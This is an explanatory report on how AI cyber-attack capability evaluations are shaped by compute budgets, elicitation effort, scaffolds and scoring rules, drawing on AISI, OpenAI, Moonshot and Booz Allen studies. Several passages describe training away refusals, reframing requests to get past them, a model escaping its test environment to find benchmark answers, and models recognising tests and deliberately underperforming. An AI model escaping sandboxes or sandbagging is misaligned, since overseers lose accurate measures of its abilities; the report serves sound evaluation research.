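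Very low limits are wasteful too, because almost every run stops before making useful progress. AISI and Irregular plotted the cost per success against the limit for some of their difficult challenges and found that it fell and then rose. It rises because beyond some point evaluators are mostly paying for runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, but the average for all runs was $40.18 because failures continued until the limit of 1,000 turns. If every successful run had cost less than $15, stopping all runs at that amount would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $360 or less.

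AISI recommends looking for the lowest point on this curve, so that evaluators don't overestimate what a success costs. The computing limit at that point fits an attacker who can retry freely and wants the most successes for the money. An attacker who gets only one try would rather pay for the 30% chance than settle for 5%, so a test that stopped at that limit would understate what this attacker could achieve.

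### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI extended this research beyond hacking. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro contain software tasks, FrontierMath has advanced mathematics problems, HealthBench has requests for medical advice, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many subjects. The study also used AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 hacking puzzles and for five models on a simulated company network, bringing the total to twelve different models.

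A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In one condition it was told whether each answer was correct, which McFadyen and colleagues call oracle feedback. In the other it was told only that its answer had been received. Each model ran five times per task in each condition. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit from its usual level to the study's, and the average scores when the same total budget was used for one long run or divided among ten runs, each a tenth as long.

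| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain, in points | Score, one long run | Score, any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
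| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting budget, which some evaluators already set high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual small budget, but all ten models tested on the hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, so those scores are lower bounds.

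Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback most realistic where a check already exists, as when a program either runs or fails. Even without feedback, their scoring is generous, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers is correct. Scores fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or the last answer. These lower scores are more relevant to an attacker who can't tell which of several answers is right.

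On average, ten short runs beat one long run on all five benchmarks, but on three of them this was true only when the total budget was close to the maximum. With smaller budgets, each short run ended before the model had made enough progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run on FrontierMath, but that result is tentative because the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems.

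Splitting the budget into ten separate tries is an option only against a non-stateful target. McFadyen and colleagues did not compare one long run with ten short ones on the hacking tasks, so it is unclear which would be more dangerous there.

### The objection to very large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at both large and small budgets matter. Results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, while results at small ones show how accessible a harmful ability is to people with little money. The gap between these two groups depends on the length of the task. According to AISI, the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week of work takes billions. At AISI's average of $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, almost anyone can pay for the hour-long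 task. A billion tokens would cost at least $200 per attempt, and each success could cost many times more if the success rate is low.

An unlimited budget can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A program that guesses a four-digit code at random will get it after 10,000 tries on average, and nobody would call that a hacking ability. If each evaluator picks a different large budget, nobody can compare their models.

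But large budgets do not help every model. On AISI's simulated company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the 100 million tokens the test allowed, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. For models that keep improving, evaluators can report the whole curve of success against budget and compare models at the same budgets. The curves would then show if one model needed a hundred times as much computing as another to reach the same success rate.

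The gap between models can depend on how many tokens each attempt may use, so comparing them at a single shared budget is not enough. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models in its data, this length rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, whereas for one slightly older model it rises from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Progress over the past year also looks about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Testing only at the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both what the newest models can do and how fast models are improving.

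AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. Such budgets would need regular updates. The newest model in the study by McFadyen and colleagues dates from April 2026, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two later models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

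Even with a curve, a developer choosing safeguards has to decide which attacker matters, and therefore the budget at which success would be worrying. Publishing the curve lets a reader with a different attacker in mind look up a different point.

### Attack and defence in dollars

Token budgets are convenient for comparing models, but attackers and defenders pay in money. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on attack with 39 Cybench puzzles and on defence with 31 questions from Boss of the SOC, a competition in which security analysts search a company's logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each model tried every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per try.

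To measure the effect of the extra spending, Kassianik and colleagues rescored the completed runs, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures.

| Model | Attack, up to $0.80 | Attack, full budget | Defence, up to $0.80 | Defence, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

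They conclude that attack improves with spending, while defence depends more on disciplined use of tools. Extra money in attack buys more commands and more chances to recover from a false start, but in defence it often buys further searches after the model has already missed the important evidence. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's defence budget to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points. GPT-5.5 gained more in defence than in attack, but it had already solved most of the puzzles cheaply and had little room to improve. The contrast is clear for two of these models, and may weaken as puzzles become easy for the rest.

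Kassianik and colleagues report a cost of $1.16 per solved puzzle for GPT-5.5. This appears to be the cost of all three rounds divided by the average number of puzzles solved in one round. Opus 4.8's total of $94.58, for instance, is more than the $81.90 that one round of 39 puzzles could cost at $2.10 each. By Irregular's definition, GPT-5.5's expected cost per success would be about 39 cents. On the same basis, the expected cost for DeepSeek v4 Flash is about 34 cents with the lower limit and 48 cents with the higher one. The 12 additional successes under the higher limit cost about $1.54 each, a small example of the rising part of the curve that AISI and Irregular describe.

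Refusals can make a model look cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of its 117 attempts at the attack puzzles and solved only 9.4%. It still had the lowest cost per solved puzzle in the comparison, because a refusal uses hardly any tokens. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol solved 87.2%, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two tests. If verification was the reason, the first score is relevant to an anonymous attacker and the second to one who has passed verification or stolen a verified account.

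Expressing both sides' costs in dollars does not yet show which side has the advantage. There is no way to convert a solved puzzle into points in the defence competition. The defence scores also partly reflect memory, since Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sol each earned about half of the points from the questions alone, without the logs. A defender has to pay to investigate false alarms as well as real attacks, while an attacker with many targets can tolerate most attempts failing. A fair comparison would need the number of alerts and attacks on each side, and the costs of analysts' time and logging infrastructure, which Kassianik and colleagues leave out.

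## How hard evaluators try to bring out a capability

A model can have an ability that a simple test fails to show. It may refuse the request, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with most of the attack puzzles before OpenAI verified the testers' account, or it may lack a tool that any competent attacker would give it. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out a model's best performance. Two teams that put different amounts of effort into elicitation can report very different scores for the same model.

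How hard evaluators should try to bring out a capability depends on the attacker. One plain request to a chatbot shows roughly what an ordinary user would get. Months of further training show what a research team could get if it had the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

### Four levels of effort

| Level | What evaluators do | Attacker it resembles |
|---|---|---|
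| Prompting | Reword the request, add examples or background | An ordinary user |
| Tools and scaffold | Connect the model to software that runs its commands, keeps notes and restarts failed steps | A skilled developer |
| Training on related tasks | Train the model further, for instance on hacking puzzles | Somebody who holds the weights |
| Refusals and safeguards removed | Test a version that does not refuse, without monitoring or account bans | Somebody whom safeguards do not stop, such as a person with a working jailbreak or a thief of the weights |

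Attackers can skip levels. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. A novice can download one and start at the last level without the skills that the other three require.

Evaluators can also combine the levels in ways that fit few real attackers. If they build an elaborate scaffold but leave the model's refusals in place, they are assuming an attacker who can write complex software but can't get around a refusal. That attacker is not the obvious worst case.

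### What $36 of computing can add

Wei and colleagues at Princeton tested how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with little money and no help from experts or stronger models. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, inside an existing scaffold from New York University. The attacker in their study has five ways to do better:

1. Run the agent again after a failure, up to 10 times per task.
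2. Allow longer runs, with up to 30 rounds of acting and seeing the result.
3. Have the model read the record of its failed run and rewrite the instructions for the next one.
4. Let the agent practise on similar tasks, then train the model on the runs that succeeded.
5. Have the model design new working procedures for the agent, and keep the one that scores best on the practice tasks.

Some of the seven earlier benchmarks and reports in the comparison varied the number of attempts or the length of runs, but none used the other three methods.

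Wei and colleagues tested the first two methods on three sets of hacking puzzles: InterCode CTF (from a competition for high school students), NYU CTF (200 harder challenges) and Cybench. Both methods raised scores on all three sets, with diminishing returns. Longer runs often failed to help because the agent kept repeating the same command. They tested the other methods on InterCode alone, where they dropped 10 unsolvable tasks, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for the final test.

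On those 36 tasks, eight hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 processor, costing under $36, improved the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to its starting pass@1 of 58%. A 40% gain would bring pass@1 to about 81%, a rise of 23 percentage points, or roughly eight more tasks.

Part of the gain comes from counting more attempts. The starting score is for a single attempt, but the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If the agent had a 58% chance on every task, a second attempt alone would raise the score to 82%. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, plain repetition would take more than two attempts to reach that score, but the 40% gain still doesn't measure only better elicitation.

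The improvement from rewriting instructions over plain repetition is cleaner evidence because both methods get the same number of attempts. Rewriting took one extra model call per attempt and was the most effective of the five methods within the budget.

The agent produced only 33 successful practice runs, but training on them for five passes improved its results on tasks it had not seen. With ten passes, pass@1 on the practice tasks rose, but the model's solutions became less varied and pass@k fell for larger values of k. Heavier training may therefore help an attacker who gets one attempt but make the model less useful to one who can keep trying.

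A stateful target rules out repetition and rewritten instructions, so the attacker has to prepare in advance by training the model or improving its procedure, both of which take a lot of computing. Wei and colleagues therefore expect attackers with small budgets to gain most against targets that allow retries. They recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and the length of runs until scores stop improving, and show that they have reached this point.

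### A scaffold and a ranking

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published in September by the consulting firm Booz Allen, ranks nine American and nine Chinese models as attackers on a live corporate network. Unlike the Princeton agent, these models had no scaffold. Each one controlled an attacking computer and typed one command at a time, with no menu of tools. Each model's score is the average of two results, one for finding flaws in compiled programs and one for how far it got through an intrusion, from first access to full administrative control. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, Grok-4.5 second with 49 and Claude Sonnet 5 fifteenth with 13.

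Booz Allen also tried Claude Sonnet, which had ranked fifteenth, with an attack harness (another name for a scaffold) and found that it rivalled the top-ranked model, Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*).

This is strong evidence that a score without a scaffold can badly understate the danger from a model, but weaker evidence that the models are equally dangerous. Booz Allen names only Sonnet as having had a harness, and the comparison is between Sonnet with a harness and Mythos without one. Mythos might lead again if all 18 models had equally good harnesses. The firm says it does not yet know how far open-weight or Chinese models would get with good harnesses. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it launched a product for defending against autonomous attackers on the same day as the report (Booz Allen, 2026).

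It is less obvious that a harness would help a model find unknown flaws. A harness can supply memory, tools and a way to recover from mistakes. In the flaw-finding test, however, one leading model examined the vulnerable part of a real program, analysed it correctly and then dismissed it as safe. Better note-keeping would not necessarily have changed that judgement. But there is some evidence that harnesses help here too. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos, a security engineer, used one with the commercially available models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce findings from Mythos.

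Leaving out the scaffold makes sense for comparing models, because a scaffold written for one model may work poorly with another. When the same test is used to measure risk, it represents an attacker who gives a model a command line and does nothing else. Booz Allen itself warns that testing models in isolation understates the risk.

Refusals also affect the index, which Booz Allen (2026) had extended to 30 models by late October. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because the testers did not have specially authorised accounts, so the two models' attack scores apply only to a threat model in which the attacker is an outsider with an ordinary account.

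### When anyone can download the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can ban a suspicious user or add a safeguard after release. Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that a developer that releases open weights is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once copies are in circulation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI as calling the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

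Evaluators should therefore try harder to bring out capabilities in open-weight models. Anyone with the skill can download such a model and train it further, whereas an attacker would usually have to steal a closed model's weights first. Evaluators also have to allow for methods that do not exist yet, because the weights will still be available when somebody invents a better scaffold.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests of open weights should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them. Wallace and colleagues, who did this work at OpenAI, criticise other developers for reporting mainly how often their released models refuse, since determined attackers can train the refusals away.

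The attacker in the study has technical expertise, can collect specialised training data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption matters because an attacker who could build one would gain little from the release of gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialised questions, and separately in hacking, using 264 puzzles. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

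The gains in biology were large. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored 0% because it always refused, while the retrained one scored above the estimated expert score of 20%. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have missed this ability. However, the retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though part of its training was for that task. Compared with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High level, the retrained model scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest.

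The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. Scores on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Other methods, such as having the model propose several next steps and choose the best, added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures were also mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, and it had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. The Princeton agent may have gained more because it started from an older model with more room for improvement.

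OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even with this training. But the study does not rule out better results with other methods. Its scaffolds were simple, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate ones, which help an agent keep track of its work and delegate parts of it, have improved results elsewhere. Booz Allen's harness was supposed to prevent the kind of failure seen here, wasted time and abandoned approaches. The four-point limit therefore applies only to the methods tested in the study.

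### Taking the hacking data out

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, found that general training in coding also made a model better at hacking. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, it tried to lower this ability by removing security-related material from two stages of training while keeping the ordinary programming tasks.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the in-house test Moonshot used to measure the effect of removing security data. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. A version that kept the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut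 its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so the new model's other training added far more hacking ability than removing the data took away.

The removal doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker who can retry may be able to make up much of the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard, the success rates per attempt would be about 54% and 43%, and five attempts with the released model would solve more tasks than three with the other version. Since some tasks are harder than others, the attacker would probably need more than five attempts, and some tasks may remain unsolved however many attempts the attacker makes.

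The 81% applies to someone who downloads the model and uses it unchanged. An attacker like the one in OpenAI's study would train it further, and the 90.5% shows that there is ability to regain. It is unclear how much that would cost. OpenAI had halved the amount of biological data in part of gpt-oss's training, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had brought no easy safety gains, but that attackers might not gain quickly by putting the data back either. Retraining K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks with a fixed budget would show whether Moonshot's reduction is any more durable.

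### Why the result is a lower bound

Evaluators try different methods, each a combination of prompt, scaffold and training, and report the highest success rate. An attacker who can use all of these methods, and perhaps others, can do at least as well, because having more methods to choose from can't lower the highest rate. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and failed methods can't prove that no better one exists.

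This argument applies to true success rates, but measured rates also include luck. Suppose evaluators try ten equally good prompts on 36 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of success on each task whichever prompt they use. The best of the ten prompts will score about 63% on average, so evaluators who report that score will overestimate the model. They can avoid this by choosing the method on one set of tasks and measuring its success rate on another, as Wei and colleagues did with their practice and test tasks.

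Evaluators can underestimate a model if they don't test it at the upper limit of its abilities, so elicitation needs its own experiments. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) aims to reach that limit with techniques ranging from careful prompts to external tools.

Better tools can also inflate a score. A model with a web browser may look up the solution to a published puzzle, so Wallace and colleagues blocked every site they could find that contained answers. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. Escaping is a worrying ability in itself, but the resulting score no longer measures the skill the benchmark was supposed to test.

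### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do worse because it recognises that it is being tested. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company or a hidden text that serves as proof of success. Training may have taught the model to be cautious in such situations. The model could also hold back deliberately, for instance because a high score would lead to restrictions on its use.

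The effect on the score depends on how many of the tasks the model recognises. If it recognises a share r of them, and its success rate on those falls from p to q, the measured rate is (1 − r)p + rq. With p at 60%, q at 10% and half of the tasks recognised, the measured rate is 35%. More attempts may not correct the error. If the model recognises half of the tasks and never succeeds on them, pass@k can't rise above 50%, however large k is.

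Evaluators can see a refusal and count or remove it, but a deliberate failure looks the same as a lack of ability. Better prompts and scaffolds may not reveal the difference, because they still depend on the model's cooperation. Training on the task is a stronger check because it rewards success directly, but it can only reinforce successes that happen at least occasionally. Anzen Research's audit of Kimi K3 includes tests of whether the model explicitly recognises an evaluation. A positive result would be informative, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

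Whether an attacker would face the same problem depends on the attack. A real company's network has fewer signs of a test, so the model may perform better there than it did for the evaluators. An attacker who practises on an artificial copy may see the same underperformance as the evaluators did. The effect could also be reversed, because a model may be more willing to attack something it takes for an exercise. Booz Allen found that a model that has refused to carry out an attack may do so if the request is framed differently or comes with specialised tools.

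### Trying harder than any attacker

Evaluators can also do more than a real attacker would. Few criminals have millions of dollars for computing, and even fewer have OpenAI's training methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data. They also estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. A well-resourced group searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

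Attackers may not want to make the effort either. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues from a security practitioner's point of view that most attackers want easy money and can still get it from years-old flaws. Sanabria also criticises Booz Allen's report for leaving out costs, because even a five-figure cost per attack might deter attackers.

As with other generous tests, the extra effort is a problem mainly when the result is positive. It makes OpenAI's negative conclusion about gpt-oss more convincing, but if a model succeeded after months of specialised training, evaluators would not know whether a simple prompt would have been enough.

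Evaluators may not keep their advantage over attackers, however. The first person to write a good harness or remove a model's refusals needs skill, but everybody else can copy the result. For open-weight models, the relevant effort is therefore that of the most skilled person willing to publish their work. The Princeton results also show that some useful methods require very few resources.

Hints are harder to justify than training, because whoever gives them has to know the answer. A success with hints in OpenAI's simulated networks corresponds to an attacker who has an expert adviser. Hints are still useful for finding out what the model lacks, since a model that succeeds only after a hint can carry out a step but can't work out which step to take.

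In biology, Wallace and colleagues published separate scores for the released model, the version without refusals and the fully trained version. Also reporting the money and expert time each level required would show how many attackers could reach it.

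## What counts as a successful attack in a test

An attack on a company usually takes many steps, such as finding a way in, stealing a password and moving to a more important computer. Evaluators can score a model on what it knows about these steps, on how many it carries out, or only on whether it reaches the goal. Each choice assumes a different amount of human help.

### Five ways to score one attack

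Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model has an independent 90% chance of success at each. In one attempt, it completes six steps and gets stuck on the seventh. The table shows this attempt's score under five scoring rules, and the average score under each rule. For the last rule, each step also has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders.

| What counts | This attempt | Average |
|---|---|---|
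| Questions answered about the steps | Up to 10 of 10 | Depends on the questions |
| Single steps solved, with a fresh start at each one | 9 of 10, if only the seventh defeats the model | 90% |
| Share of steps completed in order | 6 of 10 | 59% |
| Whole attack completed | Failure | 35% |
| Whole attack completed unnoticed | Failure | 21% |

The 35% chance of completing all ten steps is 0.9¹⁰. The average share of steps completed is below 90% because a failure at one step also prevents every later step. The average number completed is 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.9. The chance of ten steps without an alert is 60%, so the chance of completing all ten without an alert is 60% of 35%, or 21%.

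Failures at different steps may not be independent, so evaluators can't work out the end-to-end success rate from step scores alone. A model that scores 90% on each of an attack's ten steps would complete the whole attack in 90% of attempts if all the failures fell in the same tenth of attempts, but in none if each tenth failed at a different step.

Retries within an attempt also make a large difference. A model that detects a failed step and can repeat it once succeeds at 99% of steps, which raises the end-to-end rate from 35% to 90%. Defenders who react to the first failure would prevent the retry.

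### How much human help each rule assumes

A question-based test fits an attacker who does all the work and needs only advice. TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests, has 156 questions written by scientists about mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%, above the 36.4% that OpenAI gives for an expert at the 80th percentile. A correct answer helps only someone who can carry out the procedure and describe what went wrong.

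As Gekker and colleagues note, giving credit for individual steps makes sense when a human attacker needs help with only some of them. In the ten-step example, the model's end-to-end score is zero, but a person who can do the seventh step can complete the attack. With the model doing the other nine, one expert may be able to attack several companies at once. End-to-end scores are more relevant when the attacker is a novice who gives the model a target and waits.

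Scoring a model by the share of steps it completes suits a threat model in which an attacker can take over where the model stopped. That attacker may be another model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress of an earlier, different model. An unfinished intrusion can therefore be dangerous if the victim does not clean up properly.

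Irregular's tests show how far single-step and end-to-end scores can diverge. On single network tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On long scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. If the scenarios were only chains of such network tasks, Astra would have completed all of them.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. It concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. For a model acting alone, such tests seem more likely to overestimate the risk, because they hide failures that would stop the attack. They could still underestimate the risk from a model that finds a route none of the tasks covers.

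A whole operation can also be harder than any of its steps. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method for rating difficulty by the human skill required, usually from 0 to 10. Evaluators rate each step and combine the ratings s₁ to sₙ as follows:

scenario score = coordination / 5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Because of the logarithm, the total depends mostly on the hardest step, so two steps rated 3.0 combine to 3.7. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step operation based on the methods of APT29, a group widely linked to Russian foreign intelligence. Its hardest step, moving to a second computer, scores 3.4, in the easy band. The whole operation scores 5.4, or medium, including 0.8 points for coordination. A newcomer could probably do any one of the steps but would struggle to carry out all ten as one operation.

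SOLVE+ also rates the difficulty of staying hidden separately at each step. In the ninth step, the attacker collects data from the second computer. This step is not very difficult, and most of its difficulty comes from the need for stealth because the technical work is simple. A test that ignored alerts would leave out most of that difficulty.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting a weakly defended company network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reports that it averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

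Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 50%. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 30% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 never did. The three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6 got. Most of Mythos Preview's advantage therefore came from its complete attempts, which are the ones that matter to an attacker who works without human help.

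The share of steps completed can also overstate the share of work done. The news site TechInformed reports that later steps on the range need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Step 17 is just past halfway, but someone taking over there would probably still have more than half the work to do.

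AISI found that GPT-5.5 later matched the three successes in ten attempts, while the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. The ranking of these models is uncertain because so few attempts give wide 95% confidence intervals, 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A criminal group that could get through the office network on its own might have found the model useful for the rest, and the end-to-end score did not measure that. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

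### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has no defenders and contains an attack route that its designers planted. For Zero Energy, its hardest range, AISI worked with the American security company SpecterOps to build the network of a fictional research company with much stronger protections. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), the designers planted no route in this network. The models received an objective and a computer connected to the network, but no passwords.

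GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is presumably the time of a fast run.

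Every completed run succeeded, so the number of attempts allowed hardly affects the result. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate above 78% at 95% confidence, so an attacker with a single try would have a good chance under the same conditions. Those conditions limit how widely the result applies more than the sample size does.

| Condition in the test | Attacker or victim it fits |
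|---|---|
| The models' safeguards were off | An attacker who can get around or remove them |
| Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to incidents | A victim that does not react for many hours |
| A router error let the model disguise its traffic as internal and skip the outer computers | An attacker who already has a position close to the inside |
| One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off, and updates dated from before September 2026 | A victim slightly behind on security |
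| The goal was to recover the scrambled password of one administrator | An attacker who wants control; the test does not cover theft, damage or staying in the network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | An unusual company, since most now rely on the cloud |

The result describes an attacker with an unrestricted version of Astra, a connection to the victim's network and a few hundred dollars. The attacker needs no hacking skill, because the models planned the attack and built their own tools. Getting the unrestricted model may be the hardest part of the attack. The victim is a small company with a carefully configured Windows network and nobody watching the alarms from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon.

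If the test included defenders, the two Astra models might no longer look equally capable. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 15.4 hours then has a 45% chance of finishing, and one that takes 42.6 hours has an 11% chance. Both models completed every attack in AISI's test, but the faster one would succeed about four times as often against this team. The calculation treats every hour as equally risky, but a real team would be more likely to notice some actions than others.

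AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures therefore do not show whether a professional could have used it to finish the attack sooner, or to complete it after doing one difficult step by hand.

### Old flaws and recent ones

Success can be defined in several ways even when the target is a single program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) treats these definitions as separate stages and tests models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Each of nine models had three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw. The table shows the number of flaws for which the best of the three runs reached each stage.

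| Success means | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gaining useful control inside V8's protected memory | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Reaching beyond that memory | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Running code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

If triggering the flaw counts as success, Mythos Preview succeeds about one and a half times as often as Opus 4.7. If the model has to run its own code, Mythos Preview succeeds on 44% of the flaws and Opus 4.7 on none. Anthropic points out that triggering a flaw shows only that an attacker can reach it, not that they could do harm with it. An experienced exploit developer might still want a model that only triggers flaws, because a reliable crash is a useful starting point, but a novice would have no use for such a model.

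The grading is also strict in that an attack has to work in three rounds with different memory layouts. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that this gives too little credit to unreliable attacks. The rule therefore fits an attacker with a single try better than one who sends the attack to thousands of people.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the software flaws used in the test from its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this version. OpenAI reports both scores in its launch announcement.

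Memory may not explain the whole drop of 61 points, because the scoring changed too. Under the original benchmark's rule, 100% means that for every flaw, Astra ran its own code in at least one of five attempts. The 39.0% is presumably an average over repeated runs. It can't be the share of the 20 flaws exploited at least once, because that would be 7.8 flaws. If all 20 flaws were equally hard, a model with a 39% success rate per run would exploit about 92% of them within five attempts. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so the true figure is probably lower, but the gap would still be smaller than 61 points.

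The new test also includes official releases of Chrome, while the original uses only V8. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, in which case no model could reach 100%.

Memory helped Astra in one of the original tasks, where it failed to exploit its assigned flaw from 2023 but recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore thinks the 100% may be inflated, and it probably is as a measure of skill with unfamiliar flaws. But remembering an old flaw works as well as reasoning one out when the victim has not updated their browser for two years. The 39% is more relevant to victims who are a few weeks late with an update.

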